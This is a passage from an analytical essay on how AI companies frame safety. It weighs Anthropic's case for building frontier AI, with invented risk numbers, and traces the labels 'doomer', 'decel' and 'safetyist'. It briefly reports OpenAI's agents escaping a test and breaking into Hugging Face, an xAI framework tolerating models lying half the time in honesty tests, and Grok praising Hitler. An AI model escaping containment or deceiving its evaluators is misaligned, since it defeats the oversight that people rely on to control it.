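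Outsiders also have no behavior to judge when a company has no public product. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is partly an objection to this approach, because people who have never used a weaker system may be badly prepared for a superintelligent one. Sutskever came to accept part of this argument. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that letting people see powerful AI had value, that even his company would release a superintelligence gradually, and that its plan to go straight to superintelligence might change.

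A company whose whole purpose is safety can still give the public very little evidence to judge it by. Anyone who trusts Safe Superintelligence, for example, is mostly trusting Sutskever.

### xAI and Meta

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to understand "the true nature of the universe". He argued that an AI system devoted to truth and curiosity would keep humanity around, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. This remedy for misalignment is shaky, because a curious system might find people worth studying without caring what happens to them.

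Musk speaks about extinction more freely than most of his rivals. In 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10 or 20%. In a framework published in August 2025, xAI named malicious use and loss of control as its two main categories of risk. For loss of control, it set a very loose limit, allowing a model to lie up to half the time in a test of honesty. xAI's mission about truth had not prevented its chatbot Grok from praising Hitler in public posts in July 2025.

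Meta doesn't present itself as a safety company. In a July 2025 letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone and criticized companies that wanted to use superintelligence to automate all valuable work. He acknowledged "novel safety concerns" but didn't list them or mention extinction. He promised to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models Meta made freely available.

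Yet Meta had already made a commitment that was strict on paper. In a February 2025 framework covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, it said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk if it could not reduce that risk. Safe Superintelligence's founders talked far more about safety, but their founding announcement contained no commitment as specific as Meta's.

### Why company statements seldom mention extinction

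The leaders of several of these companies have been much blunter elsewhere. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis, Sutskever and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) gave the possibility of existential risk as a reason to act early. OpenAI now tends to use the word "catastrophic" instead.

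Its leaders may have become less worried, or they may have decided that a milder word frightens fewer customers and legislators. The wording alone doesn't show which. Pachocki never mentions extinction in his essay, yet few documents published by large AI companies express as much alarm.

A company's mission is also a poor guide to what its staff think. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of all four companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary.

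### The November 2026 dispute over human control

In autumn 2026 the companies began to argue in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had silently accepted that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* that, in his view, people in the industry accept this because they think it is inevitable, and don't necessarily think it is good.

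In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory told her he expected a hopefully benevolent AI to end up ruling humanity. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought this one "much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die.

On November 25, Mills (2026) connected this view with Anthropic in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. People familiar with the company's internal discussions told her that some employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that if self-driving cars are statistically safer than human drivers, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths, and the same could be true of insisting on human control over preventing disasters or curing disease.

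Mills contrasted this with recent remarks by rivals. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future", though neither man named Anthropic.

Mills also quoted Amodei as saying in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and noted that in 2024 he had imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to people. But she added that he had also spoken of many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic told her that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

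Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its report. Amodei cited earlier writings in which he had argued for democratic oversight but, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), did not address his previous remarks on handing over decisions.

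His distinction answers most of the quotations, since a self-driving car, for example, doesn't govern anyone. The distinction fits less well with a passage in "Machines of Loving Grace", where he suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei offered this only as one possible future, and said the systems' judgments could derive from human values, so the passage is weak evidence that he wants AI to rule.

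The harder problem is that AI can end up governing by taking on enough separate tasks, without anyone deciding to hand over control. If AI drafted a country's budget, assessed its benefit claims and planned its defense, elected officials could keep all their legal powers but understand very little of what they were approving. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

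Amodei also accused rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

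The accusation has some force against OpenAI. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, but also that they were building an automated AI researcher and that AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Anthropic is open to the same accusation. Amodei said that AI's role in building its successors may need limits, while his company reported that Claude had written more than 90% of its codebase in September.

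Altman and Amodei disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Both have called handing society over to AI "a terrible idea", and they were competing partly over who would get credit for saying so. Politicians had noticed the issue by then, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, had just argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents".

On November 30, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development, and hours later Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They did not say who would check that companies obeyed the limits or what would happen to one that broke them, as Constantin (2026) points out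 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

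## The argument for building a technology one thinks dangerous

Anthropic's leaders call for limits on a technology that they are also working hard to advance. They justify this with the participation argument, which has four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not the careful developer does.
2. How dangerous it is depends partly on who builds it.
3. A careful developer at the frontier can make AI safer by doing better research, raising rivals' standards and influencing the law.
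4. These gains are bigger than the harm of adding another competitor.

People reason like this outside AI too. A doctor who disapproves of boxing might still work at the ringside, because the fight will go ahead anyway and someone willing to stop it should be there. But the doctor's presence doesn't make the fight more violent, whereas a new AI company may speed up the AI race.

### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

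Amodei treats the first premise as more or less settled, and in January 2026 he called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". There are good reasons to agree with him. The basic recipe for a more capable model is widely known among developers, much of it is buying more chips, and several very rich companies want the result. Anthropic had also trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, and the commercial race began without Anthropic when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

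Critics reply that the people who call AI inevitable are helping to make it so. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. In his resignation thread, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this a "hubristic gamble" and asked researchers whether "it's happening anyway" was a good enough reason to keep their heads down. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made agreements between American laboratories easier to reach. He is less hopeful about preventing a global race, and says that doing so may require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

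The participation argument can survive this objection in a weaker form, which holds that one company's absence wouldn't stop AI, even if something else could. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round, similarly argues that the company would have existed without his money because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds.

The weaker claim was easier to defend in 2021, when Anthropic was a startup with $124 million and OpenAI and Google would hardly have noticed if it had closed. Now its rivals are racing against it. If it stopped and explained why, they would have less reason to hurry and governments would have a strong reason to pay attention. Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers might carry on anyway, but that is less certain than it was when Anthropic was a startup. As Anthropic becomes more successful, it has less reason to assume that its choices don't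 affect whether AI arrives.

### Does it matter who builds it?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and on the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

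This is plausible, but care makes the most difference to misalignment in the intermediate of Anthropic's three scenarios. If preventing misalignment is impossible, even a careful company would fail, and if it is easy, even a fairly careless one could probably manage it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly thinks Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but within the range of its methods, and that if they go well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone".

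The forum post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* is an outsider's attempt to reconstruct the company's assumptions. According to the post, Anthropic thinks that aligning superintelligent systems is probably not that hard, that totalitarian regimes or rogue actors are fairly likely to misuse AI, and that AI built in the West would not be bad in the same ways. If those assumptions are right, it matters a lot who builds AI, largely because of what they would do with it.

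A second objection is that Anthropic may not be the careful developer that the argument requires. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Ivan Vendrov (2026), a former employee, writes that the company is "optimized for the accumulation of power" as long as it can still be seen as the good guys, or at least as no worse than Sam Altman. He says many of his former colleagues sincerely pursue the good, and that the company makes serious sacrifices to live up to its image of itself. But he argues that an organization of thousands of people can't aim at goodness itself, only at what its members and admirers recognize as good.

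The technology writer Molly White quotes a related criticism in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*. The critic thinks Anthropic truly believes that it alone is worried enough about superintelligence, and that this belief "excuses decision after decision" that outsiders find bizarre. In this unusual charge, sincerity makes the problem worse, because a company that believes its own excuses has less reason to stop than a cynical one.

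Anthropic's defenders can reply that the second premise only requires Anthropic to be safer than whoever would otherwise build the technology first, even if it isn't safe enough. Mowshowitz says a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". But a standard based on rivals gets weaker whenever they become less safe. If OpenAI dropped half its precautions, Anthropic could drop a third of its own and still be the more careful company.

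### What a careful developer can do at the frontier

The third premise combines three benefits, each with different evidence. The first is research. In its 2023 strategy statement, Anthropic said that many of its most serious concerns might arise only with near-human-level systems, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Nobody can study how a very capable model deceives its testers without having such a model. But a developer can study a model without selling it, and can let outside researchers study it too. Anthropic replies that models this expensive need paying customers. That is probably true, but it means most of the money and computing power goes into making models more capable.

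The second benefit is what Anthropic calls the race to the top. A spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company wants to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, and to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". In theory, if one company adopts a safeguard and still does well, its rivals can no longer say that the safeguard is unaffordable. Customers, journalists and job applicants start asking the rivals why they don't have it. The rivals copy it, and the first company loses its advantage and has to find another improvement. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that the point was "setting things up so that all of us can be the good guy".

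This should work best for safeguards that customers want for themselves. A bank will pay more for a model that criminals can't trick into emptying accounts, but it has little reason to pay more for a model that won't help a stranger engineer a virus. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. In that part of the market, companies are competing to have fewer safeguards, and only a law or public pressure is likely to reverse that.

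The race to the top is also Anthropic's reason for wanting to lead. After AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House in autumn 2026, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI included the remark in a list of nine criticisms of the company, and Amodei answered him at length on October 21. According to Constantin, Amodei said the strategy works only if the company practicing it is at the frontier. In the full reply, which Mowshowitz prints, Amodei made the milder claim that the forces behind the strategy are "hugely more effective" at the frontier. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei agreed the company could have handled the remark better.

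The milder version is more believable. Google DeepMind does plenty of safety research whether or not its latest model is the best. Anthropic once seemed content with second place. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had committed to not advancing the frontier. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, had the same impression after a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. Some employees later said this had been a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. In either case, a company that could influence others from just behind the leader would do less to speed up the race, so Anthropic has to explain why it needs to be first.

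The third benefit is influence on the law. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and that the company argued for a stronger version. Legislators listen to companies that build frontier models partly because those companies know things outsiders don't. Vendrov says that when he worked at Anthropic, its policy staff explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser on AI.

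A company can also use such influence to weaken laws. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Mowshowitz found it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but thought it "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft only put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded, because congressional offices treat a draft bill as what the sender is asking for. Although SB 53 is evidence that Anthropic's influence can improve the law, the draft is a reason for people who care about safety not to assume it always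 will.

### The harm of another competitor

Anthropic admitted in 2023 that taking part in AI development has a drawback, saying it must make every effort to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". A new competitor can give rivals a reason to hurry, discover techniques that they copy, and attract investors who would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

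In April 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, worried that Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders to behave better than everyone else when it mattered. Without that trust, he said, Anthropic's supporters were just "adding another player to an AI arms race". Matuschak includes the comment in his notes, *Anthropic*, where he also complains that the company's strategy statement did not address its own incentives or how its actions would affect other laboratories.

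Calvin's list from October 2026 shows that taking part now includes a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude taking the lead on 26% of AI development tasks. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's answer that these are ordinary business and came before his call for the industry to slow down. They are ordinary for a company that has to stay at the frontier, so the participation argument can justify almost anything that keeps Anthropic competitive, including the attempt to build recursively self-improving AI that critics condemned in November's MisAnthropic Statement.

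Defenders reply that Anthropic has sped up AI development only a little, because its rivals were going to build the same models anyway. They add that if worried people refuse to work on frontier AI, the work goes on almost as fast but is done by people who are, on average, less worried. This is a strong argument against telling conscientious engineers to stay away, though it is weaker if those engineers are unusually talented or if their presence makes the race look respectable.

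In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behavior how it would use a lead over other developers. Anthropic would race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then let AI systems rapidly improve themselves. It would then gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that makes the world safe, such as preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI. Anthropic has not announced such a plan. CA23 thinks it is deeply flawed, partly because the lead would probably be less than a month.

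Anthropic has already given up part of a lead for safety. Amodei says it had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better protections against their use in cyberattacks. He thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. By October, according to Constantin, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic will give up something for safety. It also suggests that a lead gives a developer little extra time for safety work, since four months used up a good part of this one. If CA23 is right about the crucial moment, Anthropic would have a few weeks to solve problems it has been working on since 2021, although AI systems would be doing much of the research by then.

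### A worked example

The fourth premise compares quantities, so it helps to try it with numbers. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a rival builds superintelligent AI first and 12% if the careful company does. The careful company has a 30% chance of being first if it joins the race. It also sets an example that lowers its rivals' risk by one percentage point, to 19%. The total risk is then

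0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 19% = 3.6% + 13.3% = 16.9%.

If the company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins, the risk is 16.9% plus whatever it adds by hastening the race, so joining helps as long as that addition is less than 3.1 points. If hastening the race adds two points, the total is 18.9% and the company was right to join, but if it adds four, the total is 20.9% and everyone would have been safer had the company stayed out.

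Of the 3.1 points, 2.4 come from the chance that the careful company wins and only 0.7 from its influence on rivals. This may be why a company that reasons this way worries so much about second place. The result changes a lot when one number changes:

| What changes | Total risk before any hastening | Most that hastening can add before joining does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 3.1 points |
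| The careful company's own risk is 18% | 18.7% | 1.3 points |
| Its chance of being first is 10% | 18.3% | 1.7 points |
| Its chance of being first is 60% | 14.8% | 5.2 points |
| Rivals copy nothing | 17.6% | 2.4 points |
| Rivals copy a lot, lowering their risk by 5 points | 14.1% | 5.9 points |
| Rivals cut corners to keep up, raising their risk by 4 points | 20.4% | None |

Nobody knows any of these quantities to within a few points. Amodei puts the chance of a civilization-scale disaster at 10 to 25%, a range nearly five times as wide as the gain in the first row. Reasonable people can reach opposite conclusions from the same formula, and people who work at the company or own its shares have a motive to choose inputs that favor building the technology.

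Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan for her article that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The formula shows how that could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful developer. If the careful company has a 70% chance of being first and the other numbers stay the same, it accounts for 8.4 percentage points of risk and its rivals for 5.7. The careful company is then the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but the total risk of 14.1% is still lower than the 20% without it.

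The example assumes that companies will race whatever happens, which is a serious gap. Suppose an international slowdown would cut the risk to 5%. If the careful company stays out and campaigns, the chance of a slowdown is 30% and the total risk is 15.5%. If it joins, and governments conclude that even worried people think racing is fine, the chance falls to 10% and the total risk is 15.7%, slightly worse than staying out even before counting any hastening. But if governments listen to the company because it is at the frontier, and the chance rises to 40%, the total risk falls to 12.1%. A company's effect on the chance of a slowdown could easily matter more than how carefully it trains its models.

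### Have rivals copied Anthropic?

The best-known case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI published a similar Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta followed in February 2025, and xAI published a draft the same month.

The order of events fits the theory, but others were also pushing for such policies. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, for insights behind its policy, and ARC Evals published its own case for such policies within days. Before the AI summit it hosted in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Meta and xAI published theirs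 by the promised deadline, so their frameworks are better evidence for the effect of a public promise than for the effect of Anthropic's example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have written something eventually, but Anthropic may have led them to publish sooner and to be more specific.

The evidence from biological safeguards is weaker. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make dangerous weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI probably did so because its own models had reached a similar level of risk at about the same time, rather than because it was copying Anthropic. It had written its threshold for biological risk into its framework in 2023 and had warned earlier in 2025 that its models were close to it.

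Anthropic's influence is clearer in research. In October 2023 it published a method for breaking down a small model's internal activity into features that people can recognize, and by the following July OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published work using the same basic technique on larger models. But another group had posted a similar result a few weeks before Anthropic. A nonprofit could also have published the early work, though it could hardly have applied the method to a frontier model without a developer's help.

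The practices that require the most sacrifice have spread the least. No major rival has copied the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control and supports limits on chip exports, while OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz, has stopped supporting those limits. Rivals can also influence Anthropic. Calvin's list includes the third version of Anthropic's policy, which no longer includes promises to slow or stop unilaterally. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

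CA23, who opposes Anthropic's strategy, still credits the company with having "probably counterfactually improved some of the safety practices of its competitors", meaning that some of those practices would be worse if Anthropic had never existed. This qualified claim seems about right. Rivals have mostly copied practices that required little sacrifice, such as publishing a safety framework. SB 53 may matter more than this imitation because it legally requires large developers to publish one, including those that had never cared about Anthropic's example.

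### What if every company used the argument?

The participation argument is older than Anthropic. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email later released in a lawsuit, that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That idea led to OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI's leaders later helped lead to both Anthropic and xAI. Each company was founded partly as a remedy for the ones before it, and several more companies are now competing to build AI than in 2015.

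Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies are deciding whether to enter the AI race. Each believes the risk would be 12% if it finished first and 20% if another company did, and gives itself a one-in-five chance of finishing first. Each therefore calculates that joining would lower the total risk from 20% to 18.4%. Each also expects to add one point by hastening the race, which still leaves a reduction of 0.6 points, so all five join. In fact they are equally careful, and the risk is 20% whoever wins. The extra haste adds five points, bringing the total to 25%.

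All five companies reasoned correctly from what they believed, but each believed it was the safest, and at most one could be right. This mistake is easy to make because people at a company know their own good intentions but see mainly what their rivals do. Philosophers call a related problem the "unilateralist's curse". When many well-meaning groups can each take a risky step alone, the group that most overestimates the step's benefits is the most likely to take it.

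None of this proves Anthropic wrong. If Anthropic really is much more careful than its rivals, their misuse of the argument doesn't make it invalid for Anthropic. But outsiders can't take a company's word for this, because the other four would say the same. They need evidence that a less careful company couldn't easily produce, such as independent test results or constraints that the company can't remove.

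Each of the five companies says it is racing only because the others are. If they mean it, all of them should prefer an agreement to slow down together. A company that wouldn't accept such an agreement, even with reliable inspections, is racing for some other reason.

### Soares's duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) says he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life if you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to "do everything in your power to change the circumstances".

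This argument is powerful because one can make it while accepting most of what Anthropic says. Suppose AI is coming anyway and Anthropic is the best of the builders. Then the race forces good people to endanger everyone, and they should be desperate to end it. They are imposing a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it and getting rich by doing so, and governments will listen to them more readily than to most campaigners. Someone who claims to have no choice but makes little effort to get a better one doesn't seem to mean it.

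Soares thinks Anthropic fails this test, partly because its leaders won't speak plainly. According to Soares, when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in a September 2026 interview whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation and said that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. Soares says the closest Amodei came to an answer was to describe the chance of things going wrong as "not all that high". That is a strange way to describe the risk to the public if Amodei still believes his estimate of 10 to 25%.

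Amodei can reply that he has done more to change the circumstances than almost any other chief executive. In his answer to Calvin, he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially, including its support for SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular, its clash with the Pentagon and the delay to Mythos. He has also called publicly for a speed limit on AI, which many people in his position would consider bad for business. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

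But Soares demands that a company do everything in its power, which is a much higher standard than being better than other chief executives. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, Cimino explained that it left out Amodei's ideas about pacing AI because the company was still working out "if or how they can be converted into policy language". A company that can arrange $500 billion of computing power could presumably have hired more lawyers to do this sooner, though new ideas do take time to turn into law. By November Amodei had published principles for AI legislation and a list of steps that Anthropic was voluntarily taking toward them.

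## What "doomer", "decel" and "safetyist" mean, and whom they fit

Some critics apply the word "doomer" both to Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and to Soares, who campaigns to halt the company's work and accuses Amodei of doing far too little about the dangers of AI. The word fits both men partly because they share something important and partly because it is too vague to be much use. "Decel" and "safetyist" have different histories, and neither fits Anthropic well.

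### Where the words came from

"Doomer" is older than the argument about AI. In the mid-2000s it meant someone who expected oil to run short and industrial society to collapse soon afterward. In 2008 a Canadian newspaper described Paul Chefurka, a self-described doomer whose website advised readers to eat lower on the food chain, modify their homes and consider not having children. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon Doomer, a man in his twenties who had "simply stopped trying". People soon used the word for anyone who thought climate catastrophe was unavoidable. In all these uses, a doomer thinks disaster is practically certain, so the word doesn't fit someone who puts the chance at 10 or 25%.

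The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalists, a community that tries to reason more accurately, often using probability theory. Many of its members worried about AI early. The term stayed mostly within that community and among AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public. Some critics think people use p(doom) mainly to show that they belong to the group that takes AI risk seriously.

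"Decel" comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose members called their opponents doomers and decels. Its earliest known document is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous writers. The best known of them, "Beff Jezos", is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work at Google. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, accelerationists online blamed board members they called decels.

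"Accelerationism" also began as a critic's word. The British theorist Benjamin Noys took it from a science fiction novel and applied it to philosophers who wanted to intensify capitalism until it transformed society. Supporters of the idea then adopted the name. Hardly anyone has done the same with "decel", but a few people in the AI debate call themselves "doomers". One is Liron Shapira, host of the show *Doom Debates*, who billed himself as an "AI doomer" in the title of a 2025 episode.

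"Safetyism" comes from an argument about American universities. Lukianoff and Haidt (2018), in *The Untruth of Fragility*, defined it as a culture in which "safety has become a sacred value", so that people won't trade it off against anything else, "no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger". They compared overprotected students to children whose parents keep them away from peanuts. In a trial with 640 infants at high risk of allergies, 17% of those who avoided peanuts developed a peanut allergy by age five, compared with 3% of those who ate them regularly.

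Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber brought the word "safetyism" into the AI debate in April 2023 with *Against Safetyism*, an essay for the technology publication Pirate Wires. In his introduction to the essay, the editor, Mike Solana, said he was not "a blind accelerationist" and thought some concern justified, but he suggested that safetyism might be more dangerous than AI itself. Hobart and Huber developed this idea in their 2024 book *Boom*. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2025) reprints, they say the obsession with alignment could slow progress so much that it would "become an existential risk in itself".

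"Safetyist", the word for a person, has never really caught on, as the blogger Wooden complains in *A Call To Rhetorical Arms Against Safetyists*. It would also describe Anthropic poorly. Anthropic builds frontier models and uses only about 6% of its research computing for safety, which a company that held safety sacred would hardly do. Small doses of danger can make people stronger if they survive and learn from them, which is roughly OpenAI's argument for releasing models in steps. But the peanut comparison does not extend to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

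### The accelerationist position

Besides insulting their opponents, accelerationists argue that AI could help end poverty and disease, so delaying it would lead to more deaths. They generally think the risk of extinction is negligible. If it isn't, they think many AI systems competing in a free market would reduce it better than a government could. Some also believe that the purpose of life is to use ever more energy and that intelligent machines will help it do so. A few of them don't think it would be a disaster if machines replaced people as the dominant species.

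The deaths that advanced AI could prevent are a serious reason not to delay it, and a rough calculation can show when a delay would still be justified. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 200 million preventable deaths, equal to 2.5% of the roughly eight billion people alive today. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points.

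Someone who puts that chance at 0.01% should therefore oppose the delay, because there is almost no risk to remove, while someone who puts it at 10% should support the delay if it would remove a third of the risk. The case for delay is much stronger if we count future generations, and weaker if we doubt that governments and companies would use the extra time well. Much of the dispute between accelerationists and their opponents is about these questions, and calling someone a decel doesn't help to settle them.

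In *Against Safetyism*, an extract that RealClearBooks published in 2023, Hobart and Huber say that doomsday scenarios rest on questionable assumptions, including that developers can't build in safety measures, that nobody can contain an AI system and that a superintelligent one will invariably turn evil. Few of Anthropic's arguments need assumptions that strong. The company has said only that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. The assumption about containment has looked less far-fetched since OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, though containing AI may still be possible with more care.

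### How critics came to use the labels against Anthropic

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Amodei a doomer in 2025. He said a doomer who kept working on AGI must be either dishonest or so convinced of his own superiority that he trusted nobody else with it. That October, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, and in November he wrote of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) covers his claim under a headline that mockingly describes a $1 billion plot to brainwash the public.

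By January 2026, the word "doomer" had become very broad. Bove (2026) described the "so-called AI doomer mindset" as the view that "unconstrained AI will eventually amount to a net negative". That definition could include someone who thinks AI will be wonderful as long as it has some rules. Most people would also oppose unconstrained aviation, and they are not usually called doomers for that view.

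In August, Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licenses and are notorious for their queues. This criticism is more useful than "doomer" because it is about a policy. Amodei does want compulsory tests for frontier models. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) argues in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

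The attacks became more personal in September. According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, Trump's allies set out to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House that week. Sources told the reporters that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics as well as his focus on safety. One senior official recalled advising against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird".

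On October 5, Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that Moreno, a Republican senator, had accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI. Three weeks earlier, Olson (2026) had criticized Amodei for the opposite fault in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, after he proposed that AI laboratories slow down their most advanced research.

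### Three meanings of "doomer"

People use "doomer" to mean someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, someone who wants to stop or slow AI, or someone who is gloomy or insincere. These traits often go together, but they don't have to.

Suppose Maria and Joel both think there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if AI companies carry on as they are. Joel campaigns for a worldwide ban. He thinks his movement has a 40% chance of winning one and that a ban would remove the danger, so he expects the campaign to bring the overall risk down to 12%. Maria thinks the movement has a 2% chance, which would bring the risk down to only 19.6%. She thinks she can bring it down to 18% by working for a careful AI company, so she takes a job at one.

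Maria and Joel agree about how dangerous AI is but disagree about politics and about how much good a careful company can do. Evidence about treaties might change Joel's plans, and evidence about what Maria's employer does might change hers. Neither kind of evidence would show whether 20% is the right estimate. Someone with a 1% estimate could also support a ban because they think no company has the right to take that chance with everyone's life.

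Their moods could differ too. Joel might be cheerful and love organizing, while Maria lies awake at night. A salesman at Maria's company might privately think the risk is close to zero but tell customers it is 20% because that makes the product sound impressive. A hostile columnist could call all three of them doomers, but would be accusing Maria of believing something frightening and the salesman of only pretending to.

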